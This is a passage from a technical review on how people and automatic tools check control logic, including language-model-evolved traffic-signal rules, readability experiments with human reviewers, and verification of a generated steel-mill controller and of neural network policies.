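On six routine scenarios, SignalClaw's average delay was 7.8 to 9.2 seconds, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 seconds for max-pressure control. SignalClaw was the best method in one scenario and within 3% to 10% of the best in the others. Its delays also varied less between simulation runs than those of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. But Lei and colleagues ran the evolutionary search only once for each kind of rule, so another search might produce a better or worse controller.

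For special events, SignalClaw follows a fixed, human-written order of priority: emergency vehicles, incidents, buses, congestion, then normal traffic. In scenarios with ambulances, the ambulances' average delay was 11.2 to 18.5 seconds under SignalClaw, compared with 42.3 to 72.3 under max-pressure control and 78.5 to 95.3 with the neural network. The other methods could not distinguish an ambulance from a van, and the network had not been trained with any ambulances. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the test as a comparison of whole systems. Their simulated detector also never missed an ambulance.

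They made a fairer comparison by giving max-pressure control the same detector and a handwritten rule that immediately switches to the ambulance's phase. The figures are average delays in seconds:

| Controller | Ambulance every 5 min: ambulances | All vehicles | Ambulance every 2 min: ambulances | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 42.3 | 14.2 | 72.3 | 15.1 |
| Max-pressure with handwritten rule | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.5 | 17.2 |
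| SignalClaw | 14.7 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

The handwritten rule nearly eliminated the ambulances' delay. Lei and colleagues attribute the longer delays to other traffic to the rule's abrupt switching, but max-pressure control was already slower than SignalClaw without the rule, which added only 0.6 seconds of delay in one scenario and 2.1 in the other. The handwritten rule could be combined with SignalClaw's evolved rule for normal traffic, but the paper reports no test of that combination.

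The evolved emergency rule responds 11 to 14 seconds more slowly than the handwritten one, but according to the printed code it should be almost as fast. Each lane on the ambulance's approach gets ten points for every metre that the ambulance has come inside the 200-metre detection range, while other lanes get two points per waiting car. When the ambulance is 150 metres away, each lane on its approach has 500 points, compared with 40 for a lane with 20 waiting cars. Lei and colleagues attribute the slower response to the evolved rule taking account of surrounding traffic. In the printed code, however, that traffic can matter only during the first few metres, so the difference remains unexplained.

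*EvoSignal* tested its programs on simulated road networks from two Chinese cities, Jinan and Hangzhou. In each of five scenarios, waiting time was 16.8% to 49.2% lower than under the best of 12 other controllers. Waiting time here means how long the vehicles stopped at a given moment have been standing, not the total delay on a journey. The same program ranked fifth on travel time in two scenarios, and the advantages did not hold consistently in heavier traffic.

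The special features of the search explain little of the reduction in waiting time. ShinkaEvolve, a general tool for evolving programs, produced a controller with even shorter waiting times in all five scenarios when it used the same three-part structure.

Giving more weight to travel time and queue length in the score produced a program that cut travel time in the Jinan search scenario from 277.7 to 271.9 seconds but raised waiting time from 34.3 to 42.0. A public official can choose these weights without reading any code, and should probably do so before the search begins.

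The winning program is much harder to read than SignalClaw's rule because its scores combine pressure, waiting and approaching vehicles, traffic beyond the lights and the time since each phase was last chosen. Some parts are still easy to interpret. At regular decision points, the program multiplies the current phase's score by 0.4 and the other phases' scores by 0.95, so the current phase stays green only if its original score is at least about 2.4 times the highest of the others. This preference for switching may help explain why the program does better on waiting time than on travel time, since every switch adds five seconds of yellow.

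Another part lowers the scores when neighbouring junctions are busy. It subtracts the same amount from every phase, so it cannot change which phase is chosen. A reader could spend time working out its purpose before noticing this.

### What does readability cost in performance?

Kohler and colleagues distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks. They compared the policies' rewards with their readability, which they measured by calculation speed and program size. No form of policy gave the best compromise between the two in every task. A small neural network did best in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and a tree did best in the video game Pong. None of the smaller policies scored high enough in the game Seaquest to count as solving it.

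Simpler policies did not always perform worse. In LunarLander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce its reward, and in Pong only policies that were simple enough by the study's measure solved the game. The number of measurements best predicted how long a good policy took to calculate a command. Pong has 20 measurements and Seaquest has 180, so the same method may work for a small junction but fail for a control room with hundreds of sensors.

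For routine traffic, readable code appears to add little delay. SignalClaw's delay was at most 0.8 seconds longer than the neural network's, and it was shorter in two of six scenarios. However, Lei and colleagues chose a fairly basic network, and a better one might widen the gap. SignalClaw's longer code also had no clear advantage over π-Light's one-line formulas, which had shorter delays in three of the six scenarios. An agency that handles ambulances separately might therefore prefer the formula.

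### Code for industrial controllers

Engineers have also begun to use language models to write code for programmable logic controllers. Structured text suits this work because it is ordinary text, whereas the meaning of a ladder diagram also depends on how its parts connect. The loop of writing, testing and revising can work in a plant too, if the engineers have a realistic simulator and a score that covers dangerous conditions as well as average performance.

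Checking such code takes more than SignalClaw's trial run with made-up inputs, which only shows that a rule returns a number. An industrial program often stores values between cycles, as the structured-text version of the crossing rule does with ChangeToB. A test with one set of inputs could pass even if the line that resets a stored value is missing, so engineers have to test sequences of events, such as a start followed by a fault, a reset and a restart.

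A language model may also implement an incomplete request exactly as written. If nobody specifies what a pump should do when the level sensor fails, the code may compile, pass every requested test and still run the tank dry. Inadequate specification was the most common primary cause in HSE's incident analysis.

### Have traffic engineers tested these programs?

None of these traffic papers reports a test of whether independent traffic engineers could understand the evolved code. Lei and colleagues rate their rules as readable and modifiable based on the rules' length and structure and on their own checks. They leave it to future work to measure how well engineers understand the rules, how accurately they edit them and how long they need.

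Wang and colleagues value the language model's explanations because they follow traffic engineering logic, but warn that additional changes make code harder to interpret and maintain. They therefore concentrated on a relatively simple program, although a longer search had found one with a slightly higher score. *EvoSignal* warns that code may behave differently from the language model's explanation of it. An engineer who reads only the explanation of SignalClaw's rule would expect a sixth waiting car to raise a lane's priority.

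## How well do people understand the control logic they are shown?

Researchers who call control logic readable have rarely tested whether people can understand it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time. They found 25 that described their specifications as understandable to people. Three of these cited social science research in support, but none had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret the specifications.

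A few experiments have since filled part of the gap, and an older one dates from the years after the TCAS II project. None tested working operators or people reviewing code that a language model had written. Their results depend a good deal on whether participants had to judge a whole specification, predict one command, or edit a rule.

### Reading a formula

Siu and colleagues tested signal temporal logic, which uses the letter G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment". Numbers after a letter give the time window in which the condition has to hold. In this notation, the guarantee for road B at the crossing is:

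```
G ( B red → F[0,125] B green )
```

The arrow means "if ... then", so the formula means that at every moment, if B is red, then it will turn green within the next 125 seconds.

The G at the front is easy to overlook. Without it, the formula covers only the moment when the system starts, so a controller that gave B one green in the first two minutes and none afterwards would satisfy it. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers who already knew a similar logic made this kind of mistake, ignoring a G or an F or adding one that wasn't there.

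Formulas that a computer has learned from data can be much harder to read. Siu and colleagues give this one as a simple case:

```
(P and Q) or (not P and R)

P = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
Q = G[473,490] (v ≥ 3.31)
R = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

(P, Q, R, "and", "or" and "not" replace the original symbols.) There are two ways to satisfy the formula. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, and v stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. In the second, z reaches 1.69 at least once between 470 and 491, and y is below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491. A reader of this English version would still have to find out what z, v and y measure and why 1.69 matters.

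### Judging whether a rule is safe

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that writes specifications in mathematical logic and checks them. Each participant saw 30 positions from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never move.

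Each position came with a specification for blue's plan. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. If they thought not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They earned $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers earned another $25.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 answers right, or 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

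The participants leaned towards approval. They were more often right than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although the question was about all possible plans.

The same shortcut could mislead an auditor at the crossing who wants to know whether the 125-second guarantee keeps B's queue from growing. The formula allows a controller to give B only 10 seconds of green in every 135, which is too little in heavier traffic. The auditor could miss this by imagining only a controller that satisfies the formula and gives B a full minute of green in every round, which would clear the queue.

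Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The 49 who knew less about formal methods were slightly more confident when they were right. The 13 who knew more were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). A manager therefore couldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

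Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem, because the English text had none.

More complex specifications were not significantly harder either, though there was a slight trend in that direction. All the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols and at most four levels of nesting, so the experiment provides little evidence about specifications that run to hundreds of pages.

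People seem to do better when they judge one sequence of events instead of every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of Greenman and colleagues' data in which participants decided whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment, but Greenman and colleagues' participants had all studied or used the logic before, and they chose between two answers instead of three. Even so, in one of the three rounds they did not reliably recognise sequences that violated the formula.

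### Predicting the next command

Decision trees look more useful when the task is to predict a single command. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues recruited 231 people online to predict what a simulated car would do on a three-lane highway. Participants watched the car drive for a minute, then saw four eight-second clips and chose the car's next actions from five options.

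Participants then repeated the task with the car's control policy in front of them. Each saw it as a decision tree, a description in ordinary English, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a program made of if-else statements.

The researchers estimated that people with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the ordinary description, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified one. They also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

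score = (sum of c × d with the policy) − (sum of c × d without it)

Here c is the participant's confidence in an answer, from 0.2 to 1, and d is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who went from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a right answer with confidence 0.8 would gain 1.4 points. On this measure, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified text.

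Tambwekar and colleagues report the opposite for people with little computing experience, who scored better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The size of this reversal is unclear. The paper gives a difference of 2.2 points between tree and text for this group, but the figure comes from a regression with interaction terms, so it could mean that the tree's 2.5-point advantage shrinks by 2.2 points rather than that the text wins by 2.2. Either way, a format that helps programmers may do little for a signaller who has never programmed.

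Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, though overall they predicted worse with the text. If a railway asked its staff which display they liked best, it might therefore choose one that they use badly. The program got the lowest ratings for ease of use, and one participant called it "functionally useless" for the task.

First impressions also affected people's attitudes. Some people saw an opening video in which the car reached the finish line, and others saw one in which it crashed, although the same policy was driving in both. People who saw it finish had a better attitude towards it, but they predicted its actions no more accurately than those who saw it crash.

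Online workers wrote the English descriptions used in the experiment. The researchers checked these for accuracy, but clumsy writing, rather than the format, could still account for some of the tree's advantage.

A smaller study also favoured trees, though on weaker evidence. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart: a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network with simplified numbers. The participants worked out what each policy would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and they rated both easier to understand and use.

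However, Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many answers were right, so a fast wrong answer would count in the tree's favour as much as a fast right one. The simplified network was also easier to work through than the original. When participants saw the original afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

Lipton's distinction between working out one decision and reading a whole policy may explain why trees helped in the highway experiment but not in capture the flag. To decide whether a rule is safe, a reader has to consider every path through the tree and everything that could happen along it. However, no experiment here compared the two tasks directly.

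Predicting a command is also different from noticing that it is wrong, as the pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed. Tambwekar and colleagues asked only what the car would do, not whether it should do it, so we can't conclude from their results whether a tree would help an operator catch a bad command.

### Mistakes that readers don't notice

*Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages* (Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2002) compared several notations that aerospace engineers use for state machines. The participants were 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics, who had all received a short introduction to state machines a week beforehand. They answered questions about small specifications of real systems, such as an altitude switch and part of an airliner's flight management system. They had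 to find a given rule, explain it, work out what the system would do, and make a change. There was no time limit, and sessions lasted between two and three-quarters and four hours.

Nine of the 12 students ranked AND/OR tables as the most readable notation for the conditions that trigger a change of state, ahead of English text, drawings of logic gates and logical formulas. Seven ranked formulas last. But the students answered most of the questions correctly in all four notations, so the rankings are better evidence of preference than of understanding. The clearest difference in performance was that four students got an edit to the formulas wrong, mainly because they mismatched the brackets.

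The rankings may also favour the AND/OR tables because some of the participants seem to have come from the research group that had developed them. In the thesis behind the paper, *Investigating the Readability of Formal Specification Languages*, Zimmerman (2001) thanks "my labmates and the rest of my subjects".

The results for three other features are more informative, because the students' performance differed sharply between versions of the same specification:

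| Feature | Students who found the version with it more readable | Results with the feature | Results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States grouped inside larger states | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 missed a possible change of state | No such mistakes |
| Internal events | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 made an edit correctly | 12 of 12 made a similar edit correctly |
| Macros (named pieces of logic) | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 worked out the system's behaviour correctly | 11 of 12 did so |

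The mistake with grouped states came from a diagram of a digital watch. Students had to name the states that could lead directly to "Time". In the flat diagram, every possible change has its own arrow, including the one from "Dead" to "Time". In the grouped diagram, the arrow from "Dead" goes to a larger state called "Watch On", which always starts in "Time". Half of the students missed this. Only two of the 12 felt that the grouped diagram needed special care.

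A similar diagram for the crossing might have an arrow from "manual" to a larger state called "automatic", which always starts with A green. A police officer who overlooked that starting point could switch back to automatic control while an ambulance was waiting on B, which would give A the green light.

With internal events, the students had difficulty knowing when one part of the system has to notify another. They had to change the altitude switch so that an alarm would turn on when the altitude was in the hazard range. Most wrote the condition "Altitude = Hazard". In the version with events, the new rule works only if it is also triggered by a signal called ALTITUDE HAZARD, which the altitude part sends when it enters that range.

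The students seem to have edited the version without events first, judging by the question numbers. A plain condition was the right answer for that version, so some students may have repeated it in the version with events. Still, the result matches the experience of the TCAS II team, whose most common errors also involved internal events.

The students did better with events on one task, working out what the altitude switch would do in a given situation. Half of them failed or skipped this question in the version without events, while four of the 12 got a similar question wrong with events. Zimmerman suggests that events make the connections between parts more visible, even if people don't know how to use them correctly.

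Macros made the logic harder to trace because readers had to keep turning pages to look up the macro names. Seven of the 12 students preferred to read the version without macros, so their preferences matched their results more closely for this feature. Eleven nevertheless thought macros made a specification easier to edit. Software that expands a name when the reader clicks on it might keep the specification easy to edit without the page turning, but Zimmerman and colleagues didn't test this.

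Readers may make fewer mistakes when a specification lists the ways out of each state rather than the ways into it. Seven of the 12 students thought the two versions were interchangeable, but the group made nine mistakes on questions that restricted them to the "ways in" version and none on those for the "ways out" version. The "ways out" questions came later, so practice may account for part of this difference.

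### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use measurements that a computer can make. Kohler and colleagues measured calculation time and program size. To get even consistent results, they first had to rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of Python operations. Without that step, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many numbers they contained, which contradicts earlier studies with people.

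The two measures, calculation time and size, can still disagree after the rewriting. Decision trees looked easier than neural networks when judged by calculation time, but some networks looked easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. The better policy could therefore depend on whether the reader has to trace one command or read the whole policy.

Calculation time also misses things that make arithmetic hard for people. One of the policies that Kohler and colleagues print drives a small car up a hill. It calculates three sums and chooses the command with the largest. The first sum is:

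0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

Rounding the numbers to 1, −31 and 0.6 would make this much easier to do by hand, but the calculation time would stay the same. Rounding might also change some of the car's commands, so engineers would have to test the new version.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed using a language model as a substitute reader. Their method has four steps:

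1. One copy of the model receives a program and explains it in everyday language, without going through it line by line.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new explanation.
3. A third copy receives the explanation, but not the program, and tries to write a program that does the same thing. It makes five attempts.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of the new programs with that of the original. The best match gives the score.

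The score is based on the idea that a program is readable if somebody can explain it well enough for somebody else to rebuild it. To test the score, Bashir and colleagues made programs deliberately confusing, for example by padding policies for a strategy game with lines that had no effect. More confusing programs got lower scores. This is encouraging, but the researchers assumed that people would find the padded programs harder to read and did not check this.

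They also warn that a language model may know more about a subject than the people who need to read the program. A plant technician might not follow an explanation that another language model understands at once. But the technician might understand the program better than the model does if engineers wrote it in a specialised language that the model has rarely seen.

An explanation can score highly even if it omits a rare fault. For instance, SignalClaw's evolved rule sometimes takes points away from a lane when a sixth car joins the queue. A language model might explain the rule as "lanes with long queues get priority", and another copy might turn that explanation into sensible code without the fault. If the new code and the original rule chose the same phase in most situations, the score would be high, even though the explanation left out the detail an auditor most needs to know.

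People tend to approve unsafe rules and remain confident when they are wrong. Both findings came from giving people the task, and none of these substitutes could have revealed them.

### Would working operators do better?

Operators have both advantages and disadvantages compared with the people in these experiments. They know the controlled system, which should help them recognise a rule with bad consequences. The TCAS II reviewers, for example, were aviation experts and found real errors.

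But knowing the system may not make up for being unfamiliar with the notation. Zimmerman and colleagues expected the aeronautics students to benefit from knowing the kinds of systems in the test, but they took almost four hours, while the computer scientists took about three and were about as accurate.

Familiarity can also lead people to read too much into a rule. Siu and colleagues describe studies by Vinter and colleagues of computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification mentioned real things, the participants tended to use everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. A traffic engineer who knows that B normally gets 30 seconds of green might likewise assume that the formula for B requires it.

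The participants' lack of training may help explain the low scores in capture the flag. They had practice questions with feedback, but the task was new to all of them. Even the formal methods specialists may have had little practice checking specifications by hand, because they often use them for other purposes. Siu and colleagues think that training people to find cases that break a rule, as auditors and quality inspectors do, might help more than further training in logic, but they didn't test this. In Vinter's studies, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

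Small samples weaken some of the findings more than others. With 12 students, a seven-to-five split over which version is more readable means little. The difference in correct edits, one with internal events and 12 without them, is much larger, even if the order of the questions contributed to it. In the capture the flag study, 62 people may be too few to reveal a modest advantage for one format, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the formats work equally well.

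The simple test tasks could make the results look too good or too bad. Real control logic is usually longer than 49 symbols, and real traffic moves, while the red players stayed still. But an engineer who reviews a controller can usually take more time, ask a colleague and run the logic in a simulator, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly had to rely on reading.

The share of bad rules is also likely to differ in practice. Half of the specifications in capture the flag were invalid. In a plant where 99 of 100 proposed changes are sound, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time but would miss the only dangerous change. A good record of past approvals would therefore be poor evidence that the reviewer can find faults. A plant could test reviewers by occasionally giving them a change with a known fault and removing it before it reaches the controller.

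Siu and colleagues suggest two other ways to counter the tendency to approve. Reviewers could compare several specifications and choose the valid one, so they couldn't simply approve whatever they were shown. Designers could also show a rule alongside examples of what it allows. For the guarantee at the crossing, one example could be a timeline in which B gets 10 seconds of green in every 135 while its queue keeps growing.

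## What can automatic checking establish that reading cannot?

Readers judged only 45% of the capture-the-flag specifications correctly, whereas a computer can check every possible case. However, it checks only the property someone has written down, and often only on a model of the real system. Automatic methods differ in what they guarantee and what they assume.

### Testing, model checking, constraint solving and monitoring

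Testing means running the controller on chosen inputs and comparing its commands with the expected ones. It guarantees only that the controller behaved correctly in those runs, but it needs few assumptions because engineers can test the real cabinet with its real timers and wiring. A computer can also generate the tests. In property-based testing, it draws random inputs and checks every result against a general rule, such as "never both green". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes falsification, a deliberate search for inputs that break a rule. If the search finds none, the controller may still break the rule on inputs the search didn't try.

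Model checking explores every sequence of events that a model of the system allows. It either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence that violates the property. The result applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it.

The number of possible states limits model checking in practice. Suppose a model of the crossing leaves out the queues and lets the score trigger a change at any time after the minimum green. It then has about 1,300 combinations of phase and clock readings in whole seconds. Adding queues of up to 40 cars on each road raises that to more than two million. Miller and colleagues had this problem with their flight guidance model, because a few whole-number inputs, such as altitude, made most properties infeasible to check. They moved the comparisons that used these numbers out of the model and fed in only the yes-or-no results.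 A model checker could then verify all 281 of their requirements in less than an hour on a 2 GHz Pentium 4.

In constraint solving, an engineer translates the controller's rule into a formula, adds the opposite of the desired property, and uses a solver to check whether any values satisfy both. Any values it finds are a counterexample. If it establishes that none exist, and the formula matches the code, the property holds for every value in the stated range, including the fractions of a second that a model in whole seconds skips. One query usually covers only a single decision or a fixed number of steps, so proving a claim about all future time takes a further argument.

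Engineers can build longer arguments with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof while a person guides it. Miller and colleagues built some proofs in less than an hour and others over days, though the finished proofs usually ran in under 20 seconds. They used the prover to look for pilot inputs that the system ignores. For example, they tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always turns the pilot's guidance cues on or off. The proof failed because the system ignores the switch during overspeed if the cues are already on. Pilots who rely on a switch to override the automation need to know about such exceptions.

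A runtime monitor compares the system's behaviour with the specification while the system runs. It needs neither a traffic model nor the controller's code, so it works just as well with a neural network. But it checks only what happens, and it depends on its own sensors and clock. It can also act too late. If a monitor at the crossing raises an alarm when B has been red for 125 seconds, there is no time left to prevent a longer wait. A monitor that can intervene, called a safety layer, could force a change at 120 seconds so that B gets its green in time.

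### Two proofs for the crossing

To prove that roads A and B never have green together, we can follow the controller through its steps. It starts with A green and B red. To change to B, it turns A's light red and, five seconds later, turns B's light green. The change back to A works the same way with the roads exchanged. No step turns one light green while the other is green, so if at most one road has green before a step, the same is true after it. This is true at the start, so it stays true, by a kind of argument mathematicians call induction.

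The proof depends on the command that turns A's light red. If a forgotten reset leaves A's green lamp on, the proof fails, and a model checker would produce the sequence "A green, changeover, both green". The proof also covers only the controller's commands. A welded relay contact could keep A's green lamp lit after the controller has switched it off, which is why signal cabinets also contain conflict monitors.

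The other property is that no road stays red for longer than 125 seconds. Let s be the number of seconds B has been red when the controller starts the change to B. Either the score or the limit can start it:

- If the score starts the change, s is at most 120, because otherwise the limit would have acted already.
- If the limit starts the change, s is exactly 120.

B gets green 5 seconds after the change starts, so it has been red for s + 5 seconds, which is at most 125. The same argument applies to A.

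This proof does not depend on the score, so the safety layer gives the same guarantee even if the policy is an unreadable neural network or a coin toss. The guarantee holds as long as the policy cannot disable the limit or stop the changeover timer.

Writing out the proof also shows what it assumes. One assumption is that the controller checks the clock continuously. If it checked only every 30 seconds, the interval between decisions in *EvoSignal*, it might check at 119 seconds and again at 149, and B would stay red for 154 seconds. A police officer's "hold A" command would also break the guarantee if it had priority over the limit. But if the limit had priority, the controller would ignore the officer after 120 seconds, so the town has to decide which should have priority.

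The proof also assumes only two roads. With a third road, C, the score could start a change to B when C has been red for 119 seconds. B would turn green at 124 seconds. Even if the limit ended that green at once, C would have to wait for another changeover and would be red for 129 seconds. An engineer who copied the rule to a larger junction could easily assume that the 125-second guarantee still applied.

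### A rolling mill with generated code

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods to audit 174 controllers for a simulated steel mill. The mill rolls a hot slab thinner over a series of passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

A language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all runs) proposed strategies, wrote a controller in Python and revised it after seeing detailed results from eight scenarios. The researchers ran this search 52 times. The best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple handwritten one, on a measure that combines the number of passes, the steel's grain size and temperature, and the use of the mill's capacity.

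The best controller's code is readable. This is how it chooses the reduction in thickness, in simplified form:

```
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= largest allowed reduction:
    remove all of it and finish
if remaining < largest allowed reduction:
    remove half of it                 # "conservative"
else:
    choose a reduction based on grain size
```

Siboni and colleagues noticed that the "conservative" branch can never run during a job. If the remaining thickness is small enough for that branch, the controller has already removed all of it in the branch above. A metallurgist who trusted the comment would expect a cautious two-pass finish that the mill never performs.

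Reading was enough to find this mistake, but the researchers argue that it does not scale. One search produces dozens of controllers, each with practically endless combinations of inputs. They therefore built an audit with five layers:

1. The audit program runs 29 checks on the code's structure, for example for forbidden operations and possible divisions by zero.
2. It carries the range of each input through the arithmetic. A slab of 5 to 110 mm and a target of 5 to 15 mm, for instance, give a remaining thickness between −10 and 105 mm.
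3. Eleven specifications define what a controller should do.
4. The constraint solver Z3 tries to prove the specifications for all inputs within the stated ranges.
5. Tests on 200 random inputs and seven edge cases cover what Z3 cannot handle.

The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. These are the main results:

| Specification | Proved | Counterexample | Left to tests | Failed tests |
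|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never roll the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the reduction within the mill's limit | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never choose a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove more from a thicker slab | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Wait longer if the grains are smaller | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Roll more slowly if the force is higher | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Vary the speed with force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |

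The perfect results in the first three rows are mostly evidence about the safety layer. Before each pass, an "action mask" blocks reductions that exceed the mill's limit or would make the slab too thin. Z3 proved the three specifications by showing that every reduction the mask allows satisfies them. The same proof would work for almost any controller that used the mask, just as the 125-second proof works for any score.

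The audit program itself had faults. Errors in its test inputs made 22 controllers appear to break safety or range rules. The program that translated the code for Z3 also sometimes kept a variable's old value when it could not translate a line. This produced false proofs for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm per pass, the best controller removes 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm from one of 7.05 mm. The 207 tests did not reveal this either. Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator so that it treats such values as unknown, and concluded that verification tools also need to be tested.

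The same jump in the rule can keep the mill from finishing a slab. In a scenario with a 2 mm target, the controller reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm. The mask allowed a reduction of 3.4 mm, which was 0.000015 mm too little to finish the slab. The controller therefore skipped the finishing branch and commanded a 0.5 mm pass. The simulator treats any reduction below 1 mm as no reduction, so the thickness stayed the same and the controller repeated the command until the simulation ended.

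The controller failed to finish the job in five of 42 scenarios outside the conditions used in the search. When the researchers simulated four different controllers for each job and kept the best result, only one job remained unfinished.

None of the 11 specifications required the controller to make progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding one that requires it to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass. The specifications covered the controller's commands but not the resulting forces. The best controller passed the audit without an error, yet in 81 test scenarios it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the handwritten one.

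### Are decision trees easier to verify than neural networks?

A decision tree divides all possible inputs into a limited number of regions, each with its own command or simple formula, and a solver can check the regions one at a time. Many neural networks consist of units that either pass on a number or output zero, so each added unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. A network with two layers of 64 such units has up to 2^128 patterns. Most of these can never occur, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

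In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced VIPER, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) compared how long it took to check a decision tree and a neural network that played the video game Pong. For five situations in the game, they calculated how far the measurements could change before the controller gave a different command. For a tree with 769 nodes, the calculation took less than three seconds per situation. For the neural network, a verifier called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and ran out of time after an hour in the fifth.

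Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons use very different software for trees and networks, so the verification times partly reflect the software. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues made a closer comparison in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (2023) by converting networks into exactly equivalent trees. Verification became up to 21 times faster for driving a car up a hill, but only up to twice as fast for balancing a pole.

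Bastani and colleagues also used Z3 to find a failure that testing had missed. A tree with 31 nodes had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in 50 simulated games, but Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers tried two repairs, a new rule at the top of the tree and a longer paddle, and Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses with either one. The original network did not fail from that position, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed from others.

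Verifiers for neural networks have developed since then, and an annual competition compares them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 adjustable numbers to about 138 million, but the tools cannot necessarily answer every question about them. The largest networks recognise images, while those closest to control tasks are much smaller. For example, each network in a set for aircraft collision avoidance has about 13,000 adjustable numbers and five inputs.

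The network that replaced the score at the crossing has 4,610 numbers and four inputs. It seems small enough for an engineer to check whether another car on B ever lowers B's score. But *OVERT* (2021) points out that verifying a policy in isolation leaves out the rest of the feedback loop. To find out whether B's queue keeps growing, the engineer would also need a model of how cars arrive and leave, and such models are approximate. For example, Bastani and colleagues' proof that a moving cart would keep its pole upright covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics.

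Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold for the running controller, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on how a computer runs the network. Such small differences can matter in practice, as when the steel mill stalled over 0.000015 mm.

Language models have now written some verifiers. The tool that came second of 13 in the 2026 competition was built over two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, so a high place is good evidence that a tool is reliable on the competition's problems. It does not rule out the kind of false proof that Siboni and colleagues found in their own tool.

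### Who checks the specification?

A proof can establish that a controller meets its specification, but someone who knows the controlled system has to judge whether the specification is right. Miller and colleagues used a model checker to find conflicts between their requirements and their model of an autopilot, but it could not determine which of the two to change. One requirement was that pressing a switch would select the heading mode. The model checker found two exceptions: a more important event at the same moment could take precedence over the switch press, and the inactive backup side of the system ignored the switch. The researchers kept this behaviour and corrected the requirement. Other counterexamples showed several modes active at once, or none when one was required, and in those cases they corrected the model.

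A property can also be true for a useless reason. For example, "Whenever the ambulance detector is on, B gets green within 20 seconds" holds in any model where the detector never turns on. An engineer can catch this by asking the checker for an example where an ambulance arrives.

Examples can also help people judge a specification. If the town asked that no road be red for more than 120 seconds, the model checker could produce this counterexample for an operator to replay in a simulator:

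| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | B turns red |
| 5 s | A turns green, with 20 cars waiting |
| 120 s | The limit starts a change to B |
| 125 s | B turns green |

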